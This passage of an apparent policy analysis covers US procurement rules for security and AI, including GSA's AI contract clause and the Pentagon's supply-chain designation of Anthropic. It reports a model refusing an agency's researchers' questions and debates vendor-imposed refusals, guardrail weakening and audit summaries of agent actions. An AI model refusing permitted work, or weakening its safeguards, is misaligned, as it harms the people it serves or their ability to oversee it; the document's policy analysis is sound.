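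Lattie and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could handle sensitive files without building their own protected systems. The department has a pilot of this kind, but it had only 75 participants in July 2025. The NSA's free security services for contractors had about 1,600 participants that August, but GAO notes that they help with only some of the requirements.

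Supporters of outside assessment point out that many contractors want it anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, and companies that dislike CMMC may have been less likely to answer. A more telling result is that only 23% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their own subcontractors. A small supplier might therefore still need a certificate to satisfy a private customer.

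### Could penalties do the same job?

If the government punished false declarations reliably enough, it might not need outside checks. Suppose a firm could save the SBA's $388,600 by reporting a false score, but would have to pay $4.6m, as MORSECORP did, if it were caught. A firm that cared only about money would lie if it thought the chance of being caught was below about 8%. The real chance is probably much lower. Seven settlements are very few compared with the number of defence suppliers, although nobody knows how many false scores there are. A small firm might also expect a smaller penalty, because the government's claim depends partly on how much it paid the firm.

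Most suppliers presumably don't think this way, and a fraud case also threatens a firm's reputation and future contracts. But such a case comes only after the violation, and MORSECORP handled military work throughout the years when its security was deficient.

An outside assessment happens before the contract and can find faults that the supplier has missed, so it ought to be more reliable, even though the supplier pays the assessor. No one seems to have compared breaches at certified and uncertified contractors, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has criticized CMMC for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time. Self-assessments have the same weakness. On the day that it made self-assessments the main check, the department asked industry whether they "improve cybersecurity posture in practice" (Holland & Knight,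 2026).

The department received more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, since the companies would have had to pay. The department's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in force at the November hearing.

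### The software attestation form

The government asked software suppliers to declare their own compliance and never made an outside check compulsory. In May 2021, after attackers had reached federal agencies through a tampered software update from SolarWinds, President Biden issued Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. In September 2022, memorandum M-22-18 from the White House budget office, OMB, required agencies to obtain a signed attestation from the producers of the software they used. The standard form was ready in March 2024.

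A senior executive had to sign a form declaring that the company built its software in a protected environment, took reasonable care over the security of code from other suppliers, kept records of where its components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities and dealt with those it found. Because the form covered how the company worked, a supplier could sign it truthfully and still ship a product with a serious flaw.

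Lipner, who managed Digital Equipment's cancelled VAX security kernel, now directs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he writes that SAFECode didn't find the attestation form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements and have the records to prove it. His main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's guidance on secure development.

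If Lipner is right, the form was little burden to good suppliers, but it probably changed little about how they worked. It could have had more effect on weaker suppliers, who had to improve, admit to a gap or risk signing a false statement. There seems to be no published count of how many suppliers signed, let alone how many changed anything to do so.

The Trump administration first withdrew a Biden directive to write the attestation into the federal purchasing regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. Then, on 23 January 2026, OMB's memorandum M-26-05 cancelled M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that the old policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and neglected insecure hardware.

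"Unproven" is fair, since the government published so little about the results. Lipner's account makes "burdensome" harder to accept as a description of the form itself, but he speaks for an organization whose members take software security seriously, and small suppliers may have found the form more difficult. The form had also been in use for less than two years, so OMB had little time to find out whether it worked.

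Agencies may still use the attestation form, or they can design their own requirements, which might be stricter. A supplier that knowingly signs a false form could still face a False Claims Act case. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. Software vendors could end up repeating work for each agency, as cloud vendors did before FedRAMP.

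## US purchase terms for AI in 2025 and 2026

Federal officials were adding requirements for AI in the same year that OMB cancelled the software attestation rule and the Pentagon suspended outside assessments of its contractors. Most of the AI requirements come from three White House memoranda, which GSA tried to turn into a standard contract clause.

### The White House memoranda

OMB issued the first two in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI and is strictest about "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A program that helps decide who gets disability benefits would count. Before using a high-impact system, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it has to monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, make sure people can overrule it, and offer a way to appeal its decisions.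 An agency that can't do this must stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can grant exceptions.

M-25-22 covers buying. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), a law firm's alert, it directed agencies to include AI contract terms that stop vendors from training models on non-public government data without permission and that protect an agency's ability to switch vendors. It also tells agencies to favour AI developed and produced in the United States. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so both leave out much of what the Pentagon does with AI.

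The third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and implemented an executive order from that July. The order required agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers.

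The testing in M-25-21 comes closest to a safety requirement, but it concerns how a system performs in one agency's work. For example, an agency with a benefits program should test whether the system wrongly rejects applicants, but it doesn't have to test whether the underlying model would help an outsider write malware or make a pathogen.

### GSA's first draft

GSA published its first attempt at a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. The draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, was intended for the schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies can order. Vendors asked for more time, so GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the schedule's next update.

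The draft applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It made the contractor responsible for models it hadn't built. A small firm selling a chatbot based on another company's model would have had to make sure that the model's developer followed the clause, even though the developer hadn't signed the contract. The draft also banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US companies.

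Its most contentious terms required the contractor to grant an irrevocable licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. They also barred the AI from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

A vendor can restrict an LLM by forbidding a use in its contract and cutting off customers who break the terms. It can also run a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or train the model itself to decline requests. GSA's draft specified that vendors didn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. On the most natural reading, a vendor would have had to drop its contractual restrictions and switch off its filters for government users, but could have left the trained refusals in place. The model might therefore still have refused an analyst's request that broke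 the vendor's policy.

The ban was also negotiable. For an individual order, the last paragraph of the draft let an agency and a vendor rewrite the licence, the refusal terms and the vendor's duty to report weaker safety guardrails. They could not change the bias terms, the ban on foreign AI or the government's right to run its own tests.

### From the draft to the final clause

Vendors objected to the draft's breadth, and GSA published a revised version on 17 June, inviting comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It received more than 75, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). GSA issued the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

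Calling the clause "final" is slightly misleading, because GSA issued it as a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's own purchasing regulations. The deviation stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and writing it in will require another round of public comment.

The table compares the three versions. The June column relies mainly on FedScoop and Mondaq (2026).

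| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No flat ban; contractors reduce the risk of foreign control | Contractors favour US-based systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
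| Bias | "Commercial efforts" to make the AI truthful and politically neutral | Detailed duties to make the LLM truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| 72-hour reports | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Incidents affecting the LLM that may affect government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |

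The narrower scope is probably the change that matters to most companies. A consultancy that uses a chatbot to draft its own invoices no longer has to comply, even if the chatbot handles a little government data. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools with LLM features among the products covered, so the clause still applies to most of what people would consider AI purchases.

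GSA had already retreated on the licence in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists this change among the revised draft's main protections for contractors. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) goes through the final clause paragraph by paragraph and mentions a licence to use the LLM, but no ban on refusals. Other lawyers' accounts don't mention a ban either. Lawyers who advise vendors would be unlikely to overlook one, which suggests that GSA removed it but doesn't prove it.

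Even without a ban on refusals, the clause could still override a vendor's restrictions, because it takes precedence over any conflicting commercial terms. If a vendor's terms of service forbid a use that the government's licence permits, the licence prevails, so its exact wording matters.

On foreign AI, GSA moved close to what M-25-22 had called for. It also exempted contractors from passing the foreign-control terms down the supply chain for models whose code, weights and training data are all public. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are public. This limit is sensible, since outsiders can run those models but can't inspect what went into their training. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued during the summer that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who wrote the model. GSA largely adopted that approach for subcontractors, who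 have to comply only if they handle government data.

The bias terms changed mostly in wording. The March draft described a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The final clause keeps the part about accuracy but drops the ban on partisan judgments, and vendors no longer promise neutrality. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, so a vendor can lose business if an official thinks its model isn't neutral.

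GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning a system at 25% of the order's value if an agency ends the order because of the contractor's failure.

### Data security and the model's behaviour

Most of the clause's requirements concern the "Basic Safeguarding of Data" mentioned in its full title. Contractors must keep government data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and generally keep it on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services. They may not train models on it without permission. They must report security incidents within 72 hours and give daily updates until they resolve them. A report that a vendor has already sent through FedRAMP can satisfy this duty if the contracting officer gets a copy.

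A smaller group of terms concerns what the model does. These include the duty to aim for accuracy and, according to MeriTalk, a requirement for "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. If the system works through intermediate steps, it must also give the government a summary of the steps it records.

This matters most for agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose an agent checking invoices for an agency opens a supplier's file, looks up a contract, finds a discrepancy and emails the supplier. A summary of those steps lets an auditor see that the agent sent the email and compare the summary with the mail server's log. C2 required audit records in the 1980s for much the same reason.

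GSA's March draft went further, requiring the system to explain why it had sent a request to one model rather than another and to link to its sources. The final clause requires only a summary of recorded steps, not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. That is defensible, because a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong, whereas an auditor can check a record of its actions. But the clause leaves a gap, because a system that records few steps has little to summarize.

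Vendors must also notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less truthful. This is the clause's most direct safety requirement, but it depends on the vendor noticing the change, and the clause doesn't seem to require vendors to test for one. If an update makes it easier to talk a model into writing malware, a vendor that doesn't test for this may have nothing to report, so compliance may be easier for a careless supplier than for a careful one, as with other attestations.

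The government has the right to run its own automated tests for "safety" and any other factor it chooses. The March draft let it keep the tests and their results secret. An agency could use these tests to check for severe harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and could suspend a model that failed. Secret tests would be hard for vendors to game, unlike the fixed algorithm tests of FIPS 140, but vendors couldn't predict what would count as a failure.

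But GSA has given agencies the right to test without requiring them to do so. The March draft didn't require anyone to test for severe harms, and accounts of the final clause describe no such requirement. Contractors can show compliance mainly with subcontractors' attestations and existing documents such as FedRAMP packages, which don't cover the model's behaviour.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

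On the day GSA published its March draft, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fought over wording similar to GSA's.

Anthropic had signed a $200m contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

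Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a later court opinion:

- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The administration calls the department the Department of War.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term.
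- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by early September.

A supply-chain-risk designation goes further than cancelling a contract, because it also stops other companies from using the product in their work for the department. A company that designs aircraft parts for the Air Force, for example, couldn't use Claude for that work.

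The dispute spread beyond defence. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule, so civilian agencies lost the usual way of buying Claude.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which let Anthropic challenge the designation in two courts. The company won one case and lost the other.

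| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Law at issue | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Anthropic's free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

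In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her conclusion that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

The appeals court didn't dispute her conclusions about motive, but held that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use such restrictions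 to block work the department considered necessary and authorized.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence for this was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department also argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

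This evidence is weaker than the ruling might suggest. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates, and almost any software supplier would be in a similar position. The decision doesn't establish that Claude was unreliable. The judges decided only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and they resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

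Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Such a law most obviously targets a supplier that hides a flaw in its product for a foreign power, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract. The majority would answer that having read the terms doesn't help a commander whose software stops working in the middle of an operation.

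On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the petition (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

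The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

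### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's argument starts from democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use puts the judgment of its unelected managers above theirs. If every supplier did the same, the military would have to plan its operations around each company's policies, some of which could change with little notice.

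The argument for Anthropic is that a seller may decline to take part in something legal that it believes is dangerous or wrong, and the government can buy from somebody else. A term allowing "all lawful purposes" also gives the buyer much discretion, since officials make the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review it for years. Laws written before LLMs existed may permit uses that legislators never considered.

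Anthropic's two prohibitions rest on somewhat different grounds. A developer probably knows better than the Pentagon how often its model makes mistakes, so refusing to let the model choose targets can be a warning about the product's limits, much as a manufacturer might refuse to approve an engine for a heavier aircraft. An elected official should want that information. But a model might be capable of mass surveillance, and a developer has no special expertise in how much surveillance a country should accept, so Anthropic's case against that use rests on conscience and doubts about the law.

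Even if the government's argument is right, it doesn't justify everything the government did. It gives the department good reason to buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, and to keep Claude out of combat systems if it fears refusals during combat. But it is a much weaker reason to stop an aircraft company from using Claude on engineering documents, where neither prohibition is likely to matter.

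### Using a purchase to remove a restriction

Earlier purchasing rules mostly required vendors to add something, such as an audit log, a tested module or a monthly scan. Hegseth used the government's purchasing power to demand that a vendor remove something. In both cases, the vendor has to decide whether the government's business is worth making the change.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor earns $40m in profit from its own defence contract and $100m from defence contractors that use its model on military projects. In this example, dropping its restrictions would cost it $60m, because some staff would leave and some customers would lose trust in it.

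| What the buyer does if the vendor refuses | Profit lost by refusing | Cost of dropping the restrictions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels its own contract | $40m | $60m | Keep the restrictions |
| Also bars contractors from using the product | $140m | $60m | Drop the restrictions |

The designation therefore gave the Pentagon far more influence than its contract with Anthropic did. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway, so either its own figures were different or it wasn't deciding on money alone. Other vendors may give in sooner, especially after what happened to Anthropic.

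The appeals court's reasoning could make this worse for safety. Developers commonly train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons, and the majority treated built-in restrictions as part of the evidence of risk. A vendor that wants defence work now has a reason to train fewer restrictions into its model, or at least to remove them from its government edition. If a separate edition is too expensive to maintain, every customer might get the less restricted model.

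But the court also relied on an unresolved contract dispute and on Anthropic's objection to a possible operation, so a vendor whose model declines to explain nerve agents isn't in the same position. The Pentagon has little reason to object to most such refusals. The full court may overturn the decision.

GSA's March draft would have applied a similar demand to civilian purchasing, where the argument about lives lost in combat hardly applies. Its wording and timing suggest a shared policy, though GSA cited M-25-22 as its authority and the draft at least allowed negotiation on each order. GSA withdrew the "any lawful Government purpose" wording after a public comment period in which many companies could object at once. Anthropic, by contrast, negotiated alone and refused Hegseth's demand two days after he made it.

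## How far the purchasing rules changed products and security

There is enough evidence to compare C2, FIPS 140, FedRAMP and CMMC. The counts in the table measure different things, though, because C2 and FIPS 140 apply to products, FedRAMP to services and CMMC to a supplier's own computers. The CMMC column describes Level 2.

| | C2 | FIPS 140 | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Login, audit records, access limits and clearing of leftover data by July 1992 | A validated module wherever an agency encrypts sensitive data | A set of security controls for each cloud service, with monitoring afterwards | 110 security measures on computers that hold sensitive unclassified information |
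| Who checked | The NSA for rated products, local officials for the rest | An accredited laboratory, then government reviewers | A third-party assessor, the sponsoring agency and FedRAMP | Mostly the supplier; the Pentagon suspended compulsory outside assessments before they began |
| Who paid the checker | The government at first, vendors by 1999 | The vendor | The vendor paid the assessor | The supplier |
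| Exceptions | Agencies granted their own, with no time limit | Agency waivers until 2002; agencies may still keep older modules in existing systems | Temporary authorizations; many agencies simply used unauthorized services | The department could grant waivers |
| How many complied | 32 C2 evaluations by 1998, including repeats | Certificate numbers above 5,600 by November 2026, including reissues | 662 services in July 2026 | About 1,100 certificates by April 2026 |
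| Effect on security | Lipner says evaluated products did no better under attack | Vendors fixed flaws in about half the modules tested, or more; no comparison of breaches | Hackers breached an authorized service in 2023; no comparison of breaches | No comparison of breaches |

### Did vendors comply?

Many vendors complied with the rules, and the evidence for this is good because the programmes published lists of products that passed. The share that complied is much harder to estimate, because nobody seems to have counted the unrated operating systems or unvalidated modules that agencies bought over the same years. The Pentagon has roughly 200,000 suppliers, so 1,100 certificates looks like very few, but many of those suppliers never needed one. The evidence is weakest where suppliers assessed themselves. MORSECORP, for example, reported an inflated score.

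A list of compliant products also doesn't show what agencies run. The government learned this in the early 1990s from a purchasing rule unrelated to security.

### GOSIP and the networks agencies kept

International committees developed the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols, a set of rules for exchanging data, so that computers from different manufacturers could communicate. The US version, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), appeared in 1988. From 15 August 1990, agencies had to specify it when they bought network products that provided the functions it covered. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) lists stimulating the development of commercial OSI products among its aims, so officials hoped to influence the market beyond government purchases.

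The rule was stricter on paper than "C2 by '92". To grant an exception, an agency head had to write down the reasons, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice in the Federal Register. But few agencies are likely to have needed one, because NIST also let them buy other network products alongside OSI ones "for the indefinite future".

The other product most of them wanted was TCP/IP, the internet's own protocols, which the Defense Department had paid to develop. According to a history quoted in an online discussion among internet veterans, many network administrators kept running TCP/IP and pointed out that the rule covered only purchases. Malis (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, remembers writing a plan to move a military network from TCP/IP to OSI while working for the contractor BBN. He is sure the plan was shelved once it had met the requirement to have one. These are memories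 from about thirty years later, but NIST acknowledged at the time that many agencies had invested heavily in the internet protocols and that fewer OSI products were on sale.

Vendors did build OSI products. NIST's register of products that had passed its conformance tests ran to more than 80 pages, although that may reflect long entries more than the number of products. Crocker (2022, also in *GOSIP & compliance*) managed engineers at a company that developed both OSI and TCP/IP software in the late 1980s. He recalls that Europe was a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue, even though OSI had its keenest advocates there.

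IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* attributes the outcome mainly to slow committees. Anyone with an interest could take part, and when computer and telephone engineers couldn't agree on a basic design, the committees included both designs. TCP/IP already worked and cost nothing to implement, while manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards one at a time.

By January 1994, the government had convened a panel to examine why the use of protocols other than GOSIP kept growing (Bradner, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, 1994). The panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs and told agencies to choose on technical and market grounds, according to the official notice that Medin circulated in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179* (1994). NIST ended the requirement to specify GOSIP in May 1995 with its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications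 (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

GOSIP was not a success, though the number of tested products would have suggested it was. The number of validated products could also overstate the effect of FIPS 140, if it's true that most buyers of one company's validated devices leave FIPS mode off.

### Would vendors have made the changes anyway?

There is fair evidence that purchasing rules led vendors to get their products certified, but poor evidence that the rules led them to add the security features being certified. Hardly any vendor would pay for a FIPS 140 certificate unless a customer wanted one, so the federal rule and the buyers who copied it must account for most of the certificates. Vendors would have sold encryption without the rule, though probably with some of the flaws that the testing laboratories found. The evidence is weakest for C2, because some products had the required features before the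 policy existed.

FedRAMP's separate government editions are better evidence that a purchasing rule changed products, since few vendors would run a second version of a service without a reason. But other customers didn't get the changes made for those editions, which suggests that the rule had little effect outside government.

None of these programmes had a comparison group, but a study of construction did. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) measured whether a rule about public buildings changed private ones. Between 2001 and 2008, some Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme that awards points for environmental design. These cities left private developers free to build as they liked.

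Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener to begin with. Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted cities by population and by the share of vehicles that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They compared each adopting city only with non-adopting cities in the same group. They excluded the four largest cities, which had no suitable match, and seven that also regulated private buildings. That left 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities.

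Each year that a city had a policy was associated with 2.1 additional private buildings registered for LEED. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, but they are comparing a yearly gain with the average of 7.4 registrations per city over all eight years. A city that had its policy for three years would have had about six extra registrations, so the effect is larger than "30%" suggests. It is closer to the account in NBER's research summary, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, in which LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities that adopted a policy.

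The researchers also examined 80 cities that bordered an adopting city but had no policy themselves. These cities gained 0.15 more registrations a year than their own comparison group, or 12% on the same measure. The result is small, but it helps address the possibility that adopting cities were quietly approving green projects faster, since their neighbours had no such reason to do so.

The study is less convincing when it compares the same cities before and after adoption. The gain among neighbours is statistically significant, but the gain in adopting cities, though still positive, no longer is. This may just reflect the small sample of 26 adopters. Overall, the study is fairly good evidence that a government purchase can change what private customers buy.

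Simcoe and Toffel think the cities' green building purchasing rules worked by ending a standoff. Developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew LEED, while architects and contractors were waiting for enough work to justify learning it. About nine more professionals a year passed the LEED exam in each adopting city than in its comparison cities, although the difference is only marginally statistically significant. Something similar may have happened in computer security when NSA evaluators taught commercial engineers about security and the engineers then changed jobs.

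Simcoe and Toffel's result for LEED may not carry over to security. They urge caution about markets where the government buys only a small share, the investment brings few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature. They cite an estimate that governments account for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, and studies in which LEED buildings rent for 3–5% more. Most commercial software seems to lack both a large government share and a direct benefit like higher rent. FIPS 140 probably comes closest to LEED, since any hospital or bank can ask for a certificate number.

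Registering a building for LEED only declares an intention to get it certified, and LEED rewards design elements more than measured energy use. The study therefore shows that the label spread, but not how much energy the buildings saved.

### New designs, or features and documents?

The purchasing rules mostly changed products' features and documentation, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Vendors could meet C2 by adding functions to existing systems and writing documents for the evaluators.

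Lipner reports a case from a former vendor employee, whose company kept all its security software on a small computer that ran nothing else. The evaluators weren't satisfied with its unusual way of controlling access and made the company build a tool that reported who had access to what. They also insisted that a machine used only for administration isolate its security functions from its other software, even though no ordinary user or untrusted program could reach it. This is the vendor's side, and an administrator might well have found the reporting tool useful. But the company had already separated its security software more thoroughly than most, and the evaluation mainly gave it extra work.

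The Orange Book's higher classes required new designs, but very little of that work lasted. In 2014 Lipner found one resulting product still on sale, a descendant of SCOMP. Versions of Solaris and Linux also offered mandatory access control, but he saw little sign of use outside some specialized national security applications.

FIPS 140 changed product design only modestly, because vendors can leave everything outside the cryptography as it was. A vendor has to draw a boundary around its cryptography, which gives it a reason to keep that code in one component. Many vendors embed a module that someone else has had validated.

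FedRAMP came closest to testing design when it asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, but it eventually approved GCC High without them. CMMC doesn't apply to the design of what a supplier sells.

Vendors may have changed how they worked without changing the architecture of their products. Most of the vendors that GAO visited about the Common Criteria believed they had done so. A comparison of product designs would not show the benefit of such a change in working practices.

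### Did users suffer fewer compromises?

The evidence is poor for all four programmes, because none has a proper comparison with products or suppliers that didn't comply. Well-known failures such as the USB drives are no substitute for that comparison.

Of these rules, FIPS 140 is the most likely to have brought some benefit, because vendors fixed real flaws before agencies got the modules. How much that helped depends on whether attackers would have found and used those flaws.

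The Pentagon should already have the data for a better study, because its contractors have to report cyber incidents and many of them have certificates. A researcher could match certified contractors with uncertified ones of similar size and business, much as Simcoe and Toffel matched cities, and compare the two groups' incidents before and after certification.

Firms that volunteered early were probably more careful to begin with, and comparing each firm with its own past would only partly correct for that. Certified firms may also keep better logs and notice more intrusions, which would make them look less secure. Separately counting the incidents that outsiders discovered, such as stolen files that turned up elsewhere, would help correct for this.

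### Why the results differ

The cost of compliance relative to government revenue explains a good deal of how vendors responded to the rules. The best comparison is between C2 and B2 in the Orange Book programme, where the same agency evaluated products for many of the same customers. Vendors added the features C2 required but mostly stopped short of B2, which generally required a new design. FIPS 140 and CMMC also fit this pattern. A small company can reduce the cost of meeting FIPS 140 by embedding someone else's validated module, while the cost of CMMC may lead a very small firm to give up defence work.

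Cost doesn't explain why GOSIP failed, since vendors paid to build the products and agencies still didn't use them. The government's unwillingness to rule out the alternative, TCP/IP, seems to have mattered more. By contrast, when ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, moved its network to TCP/IP, it stopped supporting the old protocol on 1 January 1983, and its contractors had to switch to stay connected, as IEEE Spectrum recounts. Under GOSIP, the government could have barred agencies from buying TCP/IP, but that would have cut them off from a network many of them relied on.

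Almost every vendor answered FedRAMP's test messages once a service could lose its certification for not answering. But refusing to approve Microsoft's GCC High would have disrupted the Justice Department, and FedRAMP approved it even though Microsoft had not satisfied the reviewers.

A precise test helps vendors comply because they know what will pass. A laboratory can check whether an encryption algorithm produces the right answer, whereas C2 evaluators argued for years about what counted as a "named object". But tests tend to be precise because they cover less. It is far easier to determine whether a module encrypts correctly than whether a cloud service protects its customers, so the programme with the most certificates didn't necessarily do the most for security. GOSIP also had conformance tests, but NIST's testing standard was still only a proposal more than seven months after the rule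 took effect.

All of these rules work poorly for products that change quickly, as the delays in Orange Book ratings and FedRAMP approvals showed. NIST planned to make each new set of GOSIP protocols compulsory about 18 months after publishing it, and the committees had already taken years before that. Cryptography suits a purchasing rule better because approved algorithms stay in use for a long time, although urgent repairs are still a problem.

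### What the cases can't separate

FIPS 140 had most of the advantages. Compliance was fairly cheap, the core tests had definite answers, agencies lost the power to waive the rule, and the technology changed slowly. FIPS 140 also produced by far the most certificates, but this doesn't show which advantage mattered most or whether all of them were necessary.

Judging by certificate numbers, the yearly rate of FIPS 140 validations roughly quadrupled in the four years after Congress removed waivers in 2002, but any of three other changes could have produced much of the increase. NSTISSP No. 11, the purchasing rule for national security systems, took effect in July 2002 and accepted FIPS 140 validation. FIPS 140-2 had replaced the first version of the standard a year earlier, and demand for encryption was presumably growing anyway.

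Other comparisons have the same difficulty. B2 cost more than C2, but it also required military labels that most customers didn't want, so a cheaper B2 might still have failed. ARPA set a deadline for its contractors to switch to TCP/IP, but it had also paid researchers to write free TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, and the community was small and depended on its money. The deadline might have failed without the software.

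The causes also affect each other. High costs kept most vendors from offering B2 products, so agencies had too little choice to insist on B2, which gave other vendors less reason to pay those costs. When a rule is cheap to meet, several compliant products soon become available, and officials can easily reject the rest. Even a perfect record of how often agencies refused to buy noncompliant products would therefore partly reflect vendors' compliance costs.

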